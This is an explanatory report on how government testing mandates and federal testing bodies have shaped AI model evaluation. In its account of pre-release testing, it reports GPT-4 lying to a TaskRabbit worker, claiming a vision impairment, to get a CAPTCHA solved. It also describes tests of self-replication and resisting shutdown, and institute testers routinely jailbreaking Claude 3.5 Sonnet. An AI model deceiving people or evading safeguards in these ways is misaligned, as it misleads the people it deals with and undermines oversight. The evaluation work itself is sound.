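# How government testing mandates have affected the way AI models are evaluated

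## What did governments require, and how would an effect show?

Government testing mandates for artificial intelligence legally require developers to test their AI systems, report test results to officials, or let officials run tests themselves. Most date from 2023 or later. Companies have also made voluntary commitments to governments, which carry no legal penalty if broken. The United States went from voluntary commitments to a binding reporting duty and then back to voluntary arrangements, while the European Union, China and several US states adopted binding rules. The requirements are documented, but their effect on how AI models are evaluated is harder to establish because leading companies were already testing their models before the first mandates.

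### What a test looks like

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its time. GPT-4, from the US company OpenAI, was one in 2023 but no longer is. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Many evaluations are fixed sets of tasks that produce a score. In red-teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm, and they adapt as they go. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes this adaptability as a key advantage over fixed benchmarks. It also warns that a red team's failure to find problems does not show that the risk is low.

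Developers usually publish their results in a system card (some call it a model card), which accompanies a new model and describes its tests, risks and safeguards. A safety framework is a company's standing policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Much of a typical framework consists of if-then rules. For example, if tests show that a model could meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon, the company must add stronger security and monitoring.

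OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes a simple dangerous-capability test. The company wanted to see whether GPT-4o could take the steps needed to copy itself elsewhere and acquire resources on its own. Testers gave it software tools and tasks such as loading an open-source language model onto a cloud account and setting that model up to answer requests over the internet. They also tried easier versions that included hints or covered only part of the task. GPT-4o scored 0% across 100 trials, although it completed some intermediate steps.

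A model's score usually depends heavily on the rules of the test. The GPT-4o System Card reports a score of 95% on OpenAI's coding interview for researchers, but counts a problem as solved if any one of 100 attempts succeeds. On SWE-Bench, a set of software repair tasks, the model had one attempt at each task and scored 19%. The two tests also differ in content, so the gap can't be attributed to the extra attempts alone. Still, a law that requires "testing" without specifying such details leaves developers considerable freedom to choose them.

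### How companies tested before October 2023

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it to the public in March 2023. According to the company's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it began recruiting outside experts in August 2022 and eventually engaged more than 50, in fields including chemistry, biological risk, cybersecurity, nuclear risk, law and education. They tested early versions of the model and later ones with safeguards still in development. OpenAI also built automated tests to measure how often successive versions produced hate speech or advice on self-harm or crime.

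Expert red teamers concerned with weapons ran something close to an experiment, putting a set of questions to both GPT-4 and ordinary search engines. They found that research with GPT-4 was faster, in some cases by several hours, and no less accurate. Evaluators now use the term "uplift study" for a systematic comparison of this kind, between people with a model and people with only a baseline such as the internet. Cybersecurity specialists found that GPT-4 could explain some software vulnerabilities if the code was short enough, but did poorly at building attacks that exploited them.

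OpenAI also gave early access to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an outside research group. ARC connected GPT-4 to a program that let it execute code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC then tested whether this system, running on a cloud service with a little money, could earn more, replicate and make itself harder to shut down, and found it ineffective at this. On one of the smaller tasks, GPT-4 did get a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle websites use to keep out bots). When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment.

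ARC, an external evaluator, tested GPT-4 before release but had limited access to it. ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further on the tasks in question), and it never had the version that OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and solve some problems better. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* acknowledges that a reliable judgement would need both fine-tuning and access to the released version.

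The six months before GPT-4's release are a poor baseline for comparing how long later models were tested, because neither OpenAI's account nor Fortune's separates testing from retraining. OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) describes more than six months of work to make the model "safer and more aligned", and later says the company waited to better understand the model's capabilities, benefits and risks. Fortune (2023) described the same period as six months of fine-tuning for safety and ease of use.

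In July 2023 the practice of testing became a promise. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight commitments, which appear in full in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The commitment on red-teaming covered work by the company's own staff and by independent experts, for all major public releases within scope. It named five areas:

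- biological, chemical and radiological risks
- cyber capabilities
- the use of tools and control of physical systems
- self-replication
- societal risks such as bias

The companies also committed to publishing reports on significant new models, including safety evaluations and the results of the adversarial tests they used to judge whether a model was fit for release. They could leave out findings on dangerous capabilities that would be irresponsible to disclose. They agreed to work toward sharing information on risks with one another and with governments. The remaining commitments concerned protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), rewarding outsiders who report flaws, marking AI-generated audio and images, researching societal risks, and using AI on problems such as climate change.

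In the July text, commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market (the named examples included GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2). A company that trailed the leaders could therefore keep releasing models that those commitments didn't cover. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) instead covered any model more powerful than the signatory's own best, so the commitments also applied to new models from companies behind the leaders.

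Critics immediately saw other gaps in the commitments. An Associated Press report published by PBS, *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), noted that they did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. Ee and O'Brien, writing for the research organisation GovAI in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, pointed out that the text did not tie the decision to release a model to red-team results. It also did not specify whether outside experts would see the version about to be released or only an earlier one, the problem ARC had run into. The Biden administration presented the commitments as a first step toward binding obligations.

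### Three duties and a timeline

People use "mandatory testing" for three different duties. A duty to run tests requires a company to carry out evaluations that it might otherwise skip. A duty to report requires it to share the results of any tests it ran, but does not require it to run any. A duty to give access requires it to open the model to officials, who then choose the tests. Access depends least on the company's own choices, but it only works if the government employs people who can test a frontier model.

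President Biden's executive order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), required companies to provide information and records, but not to run any particular test or give access to their models. Until federal guidance on red-teaming existed, companies had to report the results of any red-teaming they had "conducted" in certain dangerous areas. The eight July commitments included a promise to run tests and publish results, but they had no legal force, and none promised officials a chance to test a model themselves.

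The main events run as follows:

- **July 2023:** seven companies agree to the voluntary commitments with the White House.
- **August 2023:** China's interim measures on generative AI services take effect, with binding security assessments for some public services.
- **30 October 2023:** President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 (the 2023 order), which creates a binding reporting duty.
- **August 2024:** the European Union's AI Act enters into force.
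- **20 January 2025:** President Trump revokes the 2023 order through Executive Order 14148, as the White House told Congress in *House Document 119-28* (2025).
- **August 2025:** the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin to apply.
- **September 2025:** California enacts SB 53, a binding transparency law for frontier developers.
- **June 2026:** President Trump signs Executive Order 14409 (the 2026 order), which sets up voluntary federal testing before release.
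- **September 2026:** AI companies sign an accord with the White House, also voluntary.

The 2023 order was in force for less than fifteen months, a short time when a company may release only one or two major models a year.

### What a mandate could change

A mandate could affect whether a company tests for dangerous capabilities at all, which dangers the tests cover, how many attempts the model gets, and how many days the testers have. It could also lead the company to give outsiders more access, disclose more, or both. And it could change release decisions, leading the company to delay a model, add safeguards or not release it.

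Any of these five outcomes can change without the others. A company under a disclosure rule might write longer system cards about the same tests. It might also cut a test short without dropping it. Bengio and colleagues report that a red team's make-up and instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools can all significantly influence what the team finds, so the loss would be easy to miss.

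Disclosure is by far the easiest of the five to observe, so research tends to focus on it. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 signatories using only documents the companies had made public. A zero means that the search did not find sufficient public evidence, so a company that tested thoroughly in private would score the same as one that did not test.

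Release decisions are probably what most people care about, but they are harder for outsiders to interpret. In 2025, several companies released models with extra safeguards after their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues connect that step to the companies' own safety frameworks, so it is weak evidence that a law changed a release, though it is good evidence that testing can.

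### Four ways to look for an effect

The effect of a mandate is the difference between what companies did and what they would have done without it. Nobody can observe what they would have done. Wang and colleagues found this problem in the 2023 commitments, which had no mechanism for monitoring implementation, and they recommend disclosures that would clarify whether companies had changed their practices. Without such disclosures, there are four imperfect substitutes.

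The obvious way to look for an effect is to compare practice before and after a rule. The 2023 order allows two such comparisons, one around its signature and one around its revocation. A practice that depended on the order should weaken after the revocation, unless it has become habit. But other things changed at the same time. The order came about a hundred days after the July commitments, and the United Kingdom held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park within days of the signature. Any of the three could explain why a system card from 2024 looks better than one from early 2023.

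Comparing companies covered by a rule with those outside it helps separate the rule's effect from a general trend, which should affect both groups alike. In an invented example, the number of companies publishing dangerous-capability results rises from five to nine among ten covered companies after a rule takes effect, and from four to seven among ten uncovered ones. The covered group gains four and the uncovered group gains three, so the estimated effect of the rule is one additional company. This estimate assumes that both groups would have followed the same path without the rule. That assumption is doubtful here because the 2023 order applied only above a compute threshold, a set amount of training computation. It therefore covered the developers with the largest models, who had the most reason to test anyway.

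Comparing jurisdictions is also difficult because developers sell the same model in many countries, and tests done to satisfy European law can end up in an American system card. Voluntary promises have spread widely too. In May 2024, 16 developers from several countries made safety commitments at a summit in Seoul, and 17 Chinese companies made their own pledges that December. These spillovers improve practice in places without a law, which makes the law's effect look smaller than it is. The requirements in the European Union, South Korea and California are also recent, and in February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged it too early to assess in detail how they would affect risk management.

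The fourth approach is to trace a company's decision to a specific legal requirement. A company might postpone a release because officials found a flaw during a test that the law required, or add a section to its system card and cite the statute. If the dates and documents support the link, this is the best available evidence that the requirement caused the decision. But it covers only one case at a time, and companies may have their own reasons to credit or blame a regulator.

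### Rival explanations

The strongest alternative explanation, at least for 2023, is that companies were already doing what governments went on to ask for. KTVZ's *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems*, a news report on the July commitments, noted that most of the signatories already ran internal red-teaming, and White House officials acknowledged that some had already put some of the commitments into practice. According to the report, the new development was that all seven companies had agreed to testing by outsiders before release. The policy database AGORA's *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk* dates a company document describing the development of OpenAI's safety framework to 26 October 2023, four days before the order. The order therefore cannot have prompted that work, but the July commitments might have, since the document reported OpenAI's progress on them.

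Rising capabilities would push testing in the same direction as a mandate. There is little point in elaborate safeguards against self-replication until a model starts to succeed at it in trials. Incidents can have the same effect. Bengio and colleagues describe growing evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI tools in cyber operations, and a company that catches someone misusing its model has reason to test cyber skills more thoroughly, whatever the law requires.

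Competition is harder to account for because it can push either way. Business customers may want proof of safety before they buy, which gives companies a reason to test more, but the race to release models can lead them to test less. OpenAI raised the second concern in April 2023, when it called for effective governance so that "no one cuts corners to get ahead". If competitive pressure was shortening tests during these years, a mandate could have slowed the decline and still left companies testing for less time than before. A simple before-and-after comparison would then make the mandate look like a failure.

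## How did the 2023 reporting duty work, and what did companies report?

In Section 4.2 of his 2023 order, President Biden instructed the Secretary of Commerce to start requiring reports from AI companies within 90 days. A company therefore had to report only once the Commerce Department asked it to.

The order relied for its legal authority on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War, to help the government get what it needed for national defense from private industry. Presidents have mostly used the Act to obtain goods. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, President Trump used it to direct General Motors and other companies to make ventilators (Mehra 2025, *Executive Orders on AI*, Mercatus Center policy brief).

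Section 705 of the Act also lets the president collect information by requiring reports, inspecting records and premises, and taking sworn testimony, including for studies of how well US industry could support national defense. A 2012 executive order had already delegated this power to the Commerce Department, which passed it on to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), as the bureau explained in the Federal Register (2024). BIS also uses the power for ordinary industry surveys, such as one on how far US companies depended on older types of computer chip made in China.

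### Who had to report

The duty covered companies developing a "potential dual-use foundation model" or showing an intent to develop one. The order, as printed in the Federal Register, defines a dual-use foundation model as a broadly trained, widely applicable model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It must also perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify to do so. The order's examples are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. The definition includes models with safeguards against such uses.

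This definition is hard to apply in advance, because a developer usually learns what a model can do by testing it. The order therefore used amounts of computation as a stand-in until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical conditions. The interim thresholds covered:

- any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations
- any model trained mainly on biological sequence data (such as DNA or protein sequences) with more than 10²³ operations
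- any computing cluster in a single data centre with networking faster than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second

An operation is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication. The cluster threshold fits the general model threshold fairly well. A cluster running at the threshold speed of 10²⁰ operations per second would need a million seconds, or about 12 days, to perform 10²⁶ operations. Training runs reach only part of a cluster's theoretical speed, and at 40% the same run would take about a month. Owners of such clusters had to report each cluster's existence, location and total computing power, whether or not they were training a large model.

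### Working out the threshold

A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (the word fragments a model learns from). For each token, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction. Calculating how to correct the parameters then takes about twice as much arithmetic, adding four operations for a total of six.

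Take a model with a trillion parameters (10¹²), trained on 15 trillion tokens (1.5 × 10¹³):

6 × 10¹² × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁵ operations

That is 10% below the general threshold. If the developer used 17 trillion tokens instead, the total would be 1.02 × 10²⁶ and the model would be covered, though the two versions would probably have very similar abilities. Outsiders would struggle to tell them apart, since leading developers often keep both numbers secret.

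The result also depends on how the developer counts operations. Computer chips often perform a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one combined step. If a developer counted each combined step as one operation, the total for the model above would be 4.5 × 10²⁵, less than half the threshold. In September 2024, BIS proposed a rule that counted the combined step as two operations and defined training to include fine-tuning after the main run. Under that definition, a developer that used another 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations to fine-tune the example model could have exceeded the threshold.

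The biological threshold, 10²³ operations, was a thousand times lower, but it applied only where biological sequences made up most of the training data. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* observed that a developer could use more than 10²³ operations to train a model on a large amount of biological data and still escape this threshold if other data made up the majority.

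### What companies had to report

Companies had to report on three subjects "on an ongoing basis". The first was their current and planned training of dual-use foundation models, including how they protected the training process against sophisticated attackers. The second was who owned and held the model weights, and what physical and digital security protected them. The third was the results of red-team tests and what the companies had done in response, such as adding safeguards.

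The duty on red-team results had two stages. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency within the Commerce Department, wrote guidance on red-teaming, it covered tests that companies had already conducted on four topics:

- whether the model made it easier for people outside governments to develop, acquire or use biological weapons
- whether it could discover software vulnerabilities and develop ways to exploit them
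- whether it could use software or tools to influence real or virtual events
- whether it could replicate itself or spread

A company that had never tested whether its model could help with biological weapons would have had no results to report on that topic, but would still have complied with the reporting duty.

Nothing in section 4.2 instructs a company to carry out red-team testing, but the wording for the period after NIST's guidance is more open to argument. Companies would then have to report how a finished model performed in "relevant" red-team testing based on the guidance, which could be read as assuming that such testing would take place. The order described the guidelines as a way to "enable" developers to red-team their models, and the department later described its published frameworks on the risks of these models as voluntary.

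Section 4.2 did not let officials block a release if the test results looked bad. In January 2024, Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, told Boak (2024), in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*, that the government wanted to know that systems were safe before the public got them and that companies "need to meet that bar", but the order set no such bar. Boak also noted that companies did not yet have to follow a common standard for their tests. This would have made it hard for officials to compare results from different developers.

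The duty could still have affected testing indirectly. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that it strongly pushed companies to red-team and secure their models, because they would not want to appear irresponsible to the regulator. This is plausible, especially for companies that had signed the July 2023 commitments. But companies had to report only the tests they had run, which also gave them an incentive not to look for dangerous abilities that they would then have to report.

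### The survey and the proposed rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models. The survey was a single request for information, which BIS later described as a pilot in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024).

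The September 2024 proposal would have made the survey a permanent quarterly requirement. A company would have to email BIS by the 15th of January, April, July and October about any training run or computing cluster above the thresholds, including any it planned for the next six months. BIS would then send detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer, 14 days to fix an incomplete answer and seven days to respond to requests for clarification. After reporting once, a company with nothing new to report would have to confirm this each quarter until it had done so seven times in a row.

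The six-month window mattered because officials would have learned about some models before training began. A system card comes too late for anyone outside the company to ask for a different test before release.

The proposal kept the general threshold and changed several of the other terms:

| | 2023 order, interim terms | September 2024 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| General models | more than 10²⁶ operations | the same |
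| Mainly biological models | more than 10²³ operations | left to a separate survey |
| Cluster networking | over 100 gigabits per second | over 300 gigabits per second |
| Cluster location | a single data centre | no such condition |
| Timing | "on an ongoing basis" | every quarter |

BIS also added a broad category to the order's list of questions, covering any other information about a model's safety and reliability or about risks to national security, which would have let officials ask about dangers that the order did not mention. Like the order, the proposal required companies to report on red-teaming but not to do it.

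The expected burden was small. BIS estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that all new respondents together would spend about 5,000 hours a year on their reports. With 15 respondents, that would average about 333 hours each, or roughly eight weeks of one person's work.

### What became public

The Commerce Department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (October 2024) briefly reported that developers of the most powerful systems had notified the department of their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models, and the large computing clusters they owned. The statement did not name any company or model, describe any result, or give the number of companies that had responded.

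Section 705 accounts for part of this secrecy. It prohibits the government from publishing confidential answers unless the president determines that withholding them would be contrary to the national defense, but it does not rule out publishing general findings. The Bureau of Industry and Security published a report on its chip survey, which it had also started in January 2024. The report described how US companies bought older chips and how widely they used Chinese ones. The bureau does not appear to have published anything comparable about AI.

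Without such a report, outsiders cannot tell whether companies ran new tests for the survey or sent in results already published in their system cards, or how reliable the answers were. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that the order proved the government can administer reporting based on computation, but that the accuracy and completeness of the reports remain untested under adversarial conditions. Section 705 would have allowed BIS to inspect companies' records, though neither the proposed rule nor the October statement describes any inspection.

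### Did any model cross the threshold?

Some accounts say that no model crossed the threshold before President Trump revoked the order, which would suggest that the duty had nothing to apply to. For general models, reasonable evidence supports this up to mid-2024. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found in February that no publicly known model had reached 10²⁶ operations, and Heim and Koessler found that nobody had officially reported one by July.

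In September BIS wrote that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". The bureau held the survey answers, but its footnote cites a public tracker that Epoch AI had published in April, so the statement adds little to what outside researchers already knew. It also covers only models in use, and a company might have had a larger one still in training.

None of this evidence covers the four months before the revocation. Any developer that released a model above the threshold in early 2025 probably planned it, and perhaps trained it, while the order was still in force.

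The claim is wrong for biological models. In June 2024 EvolutionaryScale (2024), a US company, announced ESM3, a model that generates new proteins, and said it was trained with a trillion teraflops, or 10²⁴ operations, which is ten times the biological threshold. The October statement does not show whether EvolutionaryScale was among the companies that reported.

A company had to report if it planned a model above the threshold or owned a large enough cluster, even if it had not finished such a model. The October statement mentions both plans and clusters. It also casts doubt on the low end of BIS's September estimate, zero companies, unless the reported clusters were smaller than the threshold.

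The red-team results are harder to explain, because it is unclear which models they concerned if no general model had crossed the threshold. A company may have tested a model above the threshold without announcing its size, or companies may have sent in results for smaller models. The order's wording allows for the latter, since the interim clause covered any red-teaming "that the company has conducted" on the four topics and did not clearly limit it to models above the threshold. On that reading, a company planning a very large model would have had to report tests of its existing ones. The survey may also have asked for more than the order required, or companies may have volunteered more. The public record doesn't show which of these happened, but the October statement is good evidence that the duty led companies to report.

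### The dispute over legal authority

Opponents argued that the Defense Production Act did not authorise the reporting duty. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a campaign group that favours limited government, sued on the day BIS issued the survey. According to Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Foundation Files Lawsuit Over President Biden's AI Overreach* (2024), the lawsuit sought government records explaining why the administration had used emergency powers to regulate AI. It did not ask a court to strike down the duty. In October the Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024) called the proposed rule an abuse of the Act and asked BIS to withdraw it, warning that it could stifle innovation and put companies' proprietary information at risk.

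Mehra accepts that the Act's language on collecting information is broad. But the Act allows the president to collect only what is necessary or appropriate to administer it, and its purpose is to secure goods and services for national defense. AI was not in short supply, and in her view the order addressed speculative future dangers and general social harms. She thinks the reports would mainly have helped the government design future regulation.

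Mehra also argues that a court might apply the major questions doctrine. Under this doctrine, judges hesitate to read a statute as giving the executive branch a power of great economic or political significance unless Congress clearly intended it. She suggests that the costs of disclosure and any delays to AI products could be large enough to trigger it. BIS's estimate of 5,000 hours a year is evidence against this, although it covers only the reporting work and not the cost of a delayed product.

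The government replied that it needed the information for defense. In the proposed rule, BIS explained that manufacturers already used AI in military vehicles, signals intelligence and cybersecurity, and that more capable models would probably improve these products. Officials therefore needed to know how many companies were building such models, whether the models were reliable enough for military use, and how well they could resist cyberattacks. They also needed to prepare for adversaries who might use the models to develop weapons. BIS could also cite its long history of surveying defense-related industries.

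The reply is stronger on the content of the duty than Mehra allows. The purposes she attributes to the reporting requirement, such as labelling AI-generated content and reducing discrimination, come from the order's introductory sections on general policy. Section 4.2 refers to national defense and critical infrastructure, and the tests it covers concern biological weapons, cyberattacks, tool use and self-replication. Mehra thinks courts would probably defer to an order requiring AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries, and part of section 4.2 required something similar.

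Her objection is stronger against the proposed rule. A single survey resembles the industry studies that section 705 mentions, but a permanent duty to report every quarter and answer questions on any aspect of a model's safety looks more like ongoing regulation. No court appears to have ruled on the issue before the order was revoked.

### What revocation ended

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, ending the Commerce Department's instruction to require reports and the interim thresholds. Companies planning a model above 10²⁶ operations no longer had to tell the federal government under section 4.2, or hand over the model's red-team results. Three days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which directed officials to review what agencies had done under the 2023 order and to suspend or undo anything that conflicted with the new policy. Some later accounts, including *Hardware-Level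 Governance of AI Compute*, attribute the revocation to this second order.

The proposed rule was still unfinished. Public comments had closed on 11 October 2024, and AGORA lists the rule as not finalized, based on a copy collected that November. Companies therefore never had to file the quarterly reports. The proposal cited the 2023 order as part of its legal basis, so it could not go ahead in the same form after the order was revoked.

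The department's power to collect information came from the Defense Production Act and the 2012 delegation, not from the 2023 order. It could therefore in principle have sent AI companies another survey the day after the order was revoked, as long as Congress kept renewing the Act. The revocation also left in place the companies' voluntary commitments of 2023 and the separate agreements under which two developers had let federal testers examine their models.

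The 10²⁶ threshold briefly survived in a different federal rule. On 15 January 2025, five days before the revocation, the Commerce Department issued new export controls on AI. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, they restricted exports of the weights of closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Companies had until 15 May to comply, but on 13 May the department announced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that it was rescinding the rule.

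## What did the US government's own testers do with the models?

The reporting duty gave officials only the results that companies already had, so the government needed its own experts to test models itself. Vice President Kamala Harris and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the US AI Safety Institute during a visit to the United Kingdom in November 2023, days after President Biden signed the 2023 order. The institute was part of NIST, which sets measurement standards and does not regulate companies. The Commerce Department reported that a national security memorandum in October 2024 made the institute the centre of the government's testing of advanced models.

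The institute also published two drafts of testing guidance on managing the misuse of dual-use foundation models, in July 2024 and January 2025. NIST's list of the institute's publications, which runs to May 2026, shows no final version. The later stage of the reporting duty depended on federal red-teaming guidance, so companies probably never had to report tests that followed a federal method.

### From safety institute to CAISI

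In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum of understanding with the institute. The institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. It would also work with the UK's AI Safety Institute (UK AISI, renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025) to suggest safety improvements. NIST presented the agreements as building on the 2023 order and the voluntary commitments.

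The agreements outlived the order, though for some months the institute's future looked doubtful. It did not take part in the AI summit in Paris in February 2025. That month, *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency* (Meyer, 2025) described advocates' alarm over reported plans to cut staff at NIST. A forum post, *US AI Safety Institute will be gutted, Axios reports*, gave the number as 497 jobs, many of them in the federal programme for chip manufacturing. By May, officials were considering renaming the institute the Center for AI Safety and Leadership. According to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025), an early draft of the press release gave the office largely the same responsibilities.

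In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would drop "safety" from its name and become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the US Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The institute's duties changed less than the rhetoric. CAISI would still make voluntary agreements with developers and test their models, concentrating on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. It also gained duties more related to competition between countries: assessing foreign models for hidden malicious behaviour, tracking how widely people used them, and opposing foreign regulation that it considered burdensome to US companies.

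In April 2026, Chris Fall replaced Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as director of CAISI after Burns had spent four days in the job. White House officials had been uneasy about Burns's ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, which drew on earlier Washington Post reporting.

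On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit the new administration's priorities, and a spokesperson confirmed to Axios (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*) that both were continuing. Five leading US developers were now giving the government early access, up from two in 2024, although the law did not require any of them to do so.

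### How a test runs

The technical report on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in October 2024, gives the fullest public description of the procedure (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Staff at the two institutes first ran early versions of their tests on a small "development set" of tasks. They checked the results for faults that might be holding the model back, such as a confusing prompt or a missing software package, and fixed what they found. Then they ran the full set of tests, reviewed the results and wrote up their findings.

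Many of the tasks required the model to act as an agent, using software tools to complete a job over many steps. The testers' program sent the model a description of the task, a list of the available tools and a record of everything the model had done so far. The model wrote out its reasoning and proposed an action. The program then carried out the action in an isolated virtual computer and added the output to the next prompt. This process repeated until the model finished or reached the step limit.

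For some tasks, the testers counted a success if any one of *N* attempts worked, a measure known as Pass@N. It suits tasks such as breaking into a computer, where an attacker can easily tell whether an attempt worked and try again if it didn't. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts is about 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

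The institutes described their access as "limited" but didn't say how many days it lasted. Anthropic signed its agreement on 29 August 2024 and released the model on 22 October, so if access began with the agreement, the testers had less than eight weeks. The institutes expected ordinary users, who would have much longer, to find better ways of using the model and of defeating its safeguards. The institutes also spent far less on each task than a human expert would have cost. Both are reasons to treat their scores as a low estimate of what the model could do.

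Testers often ask for a version of the model with weaker safeguards. If the public version refuses to help with a cyberattack, they can't easily tell whether it lacks the ability or has been trained to decline. The difference matters because someone may later defeat the safeguards and use whatever ability the model has. Developers therefore "frequently" supply CAISI with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Testers can also use these versions to test the safeguards themselves, by developing an attack against an unprotected model and then refining it against increasingly strong defences.

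Officials outside NIST contribute knowledge that AI specialists lack. When OpenAI's o1 was tested in late 2024, experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped with the cyber tests, and experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biological ones. CAISI also convenes TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group through which specialists from several agencies give regular feedback and may join evaluations. The 2025 statement of CAISI's duties listed the Departments of Defense and Energy and the intelligence agencies among its partners. The 2026 agreements allow testing in classified settings.

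The developer gets the findings, and in both of the published 2024 tests it got them before release. NIST published its results after release, four weeks later for Anthropic's upgraded Sonnet and 13 days later for OpenAI's o1. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) mentioned that the two institutes had tested the model but left out what they found.

### The joint tests of late 2024

The US and UK institutes divided the work on both models and ran separate tests. They compared each new model with public "reference models" to see how much it added to what anyone could already use. The figures below come from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

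| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best reference model | o1 | Best reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public cybersecurity challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: "apprentice"-level cybersecurity challenges | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US: improving machine-learning models | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

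Most of these differences are too small to mean much. On the 40 cybersecurity challenges, a score of 32.5% is 13 solved and 35% is 14. If each challenge counts as either solved or unsolved, the standard error (a measure of how far a score might shift with a different sample of tasks) is about seven percentage points, well above the 2.5-point gap between those scores. The o1 result is more informative because o1 solved every challenge that any reference model solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them solved.

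Comparing the two rounds is even harder. The December reference models included the upgraded Sonnet, which had scored 57% at improving machine-learning models a month earlier, but the best reference score on that test in December was 49%. The testers may have changed their setup, or they may not have run every reference model on every test. The version of o1 they received also had trouble using tools, so they adapted their software to help it recover from errors. They warned that a version better suited to tool use might score higher on many of the tests.

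In biology, US testers tested the upgraded Sonnet on part of LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. Without tools, the model scored well below human experts in every category except reading tables from research papers. With specialised software, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. The UK institute also tested the model's biological abilities but did not publish the results.

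US testers tried publicly known jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing or disguising a request so that a model answers when it should refuse, and most of them got past the model's safeguards. UK testers, who added some jailbreaks of their own, could routinely get past the safeguards too. Anthropic had these findings before it released the model. The institutes noted that other models were similarly vulnerable, and that developers may have other protections against misuse.

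The two institutes wrote that nobody should read these results as showing whether a model was "safe or appropriate for release". They set no score that a model had to stay below, so each company had to decide for itself whether to release its model.

### What CAISI published about Chinese models

NIST's publications list shows no report devoted to a US company's model since the one on o1. CAISI's published evaluations have mostly covered Chinese models, which it can test without an agreement with the developer because anyone can download the weights. In his AI Action Plan of July 2025, President Trump also told CAISI to study Chinese models and publish evaluations of them, including how closely their answers followed Chinese Communist Party positions.

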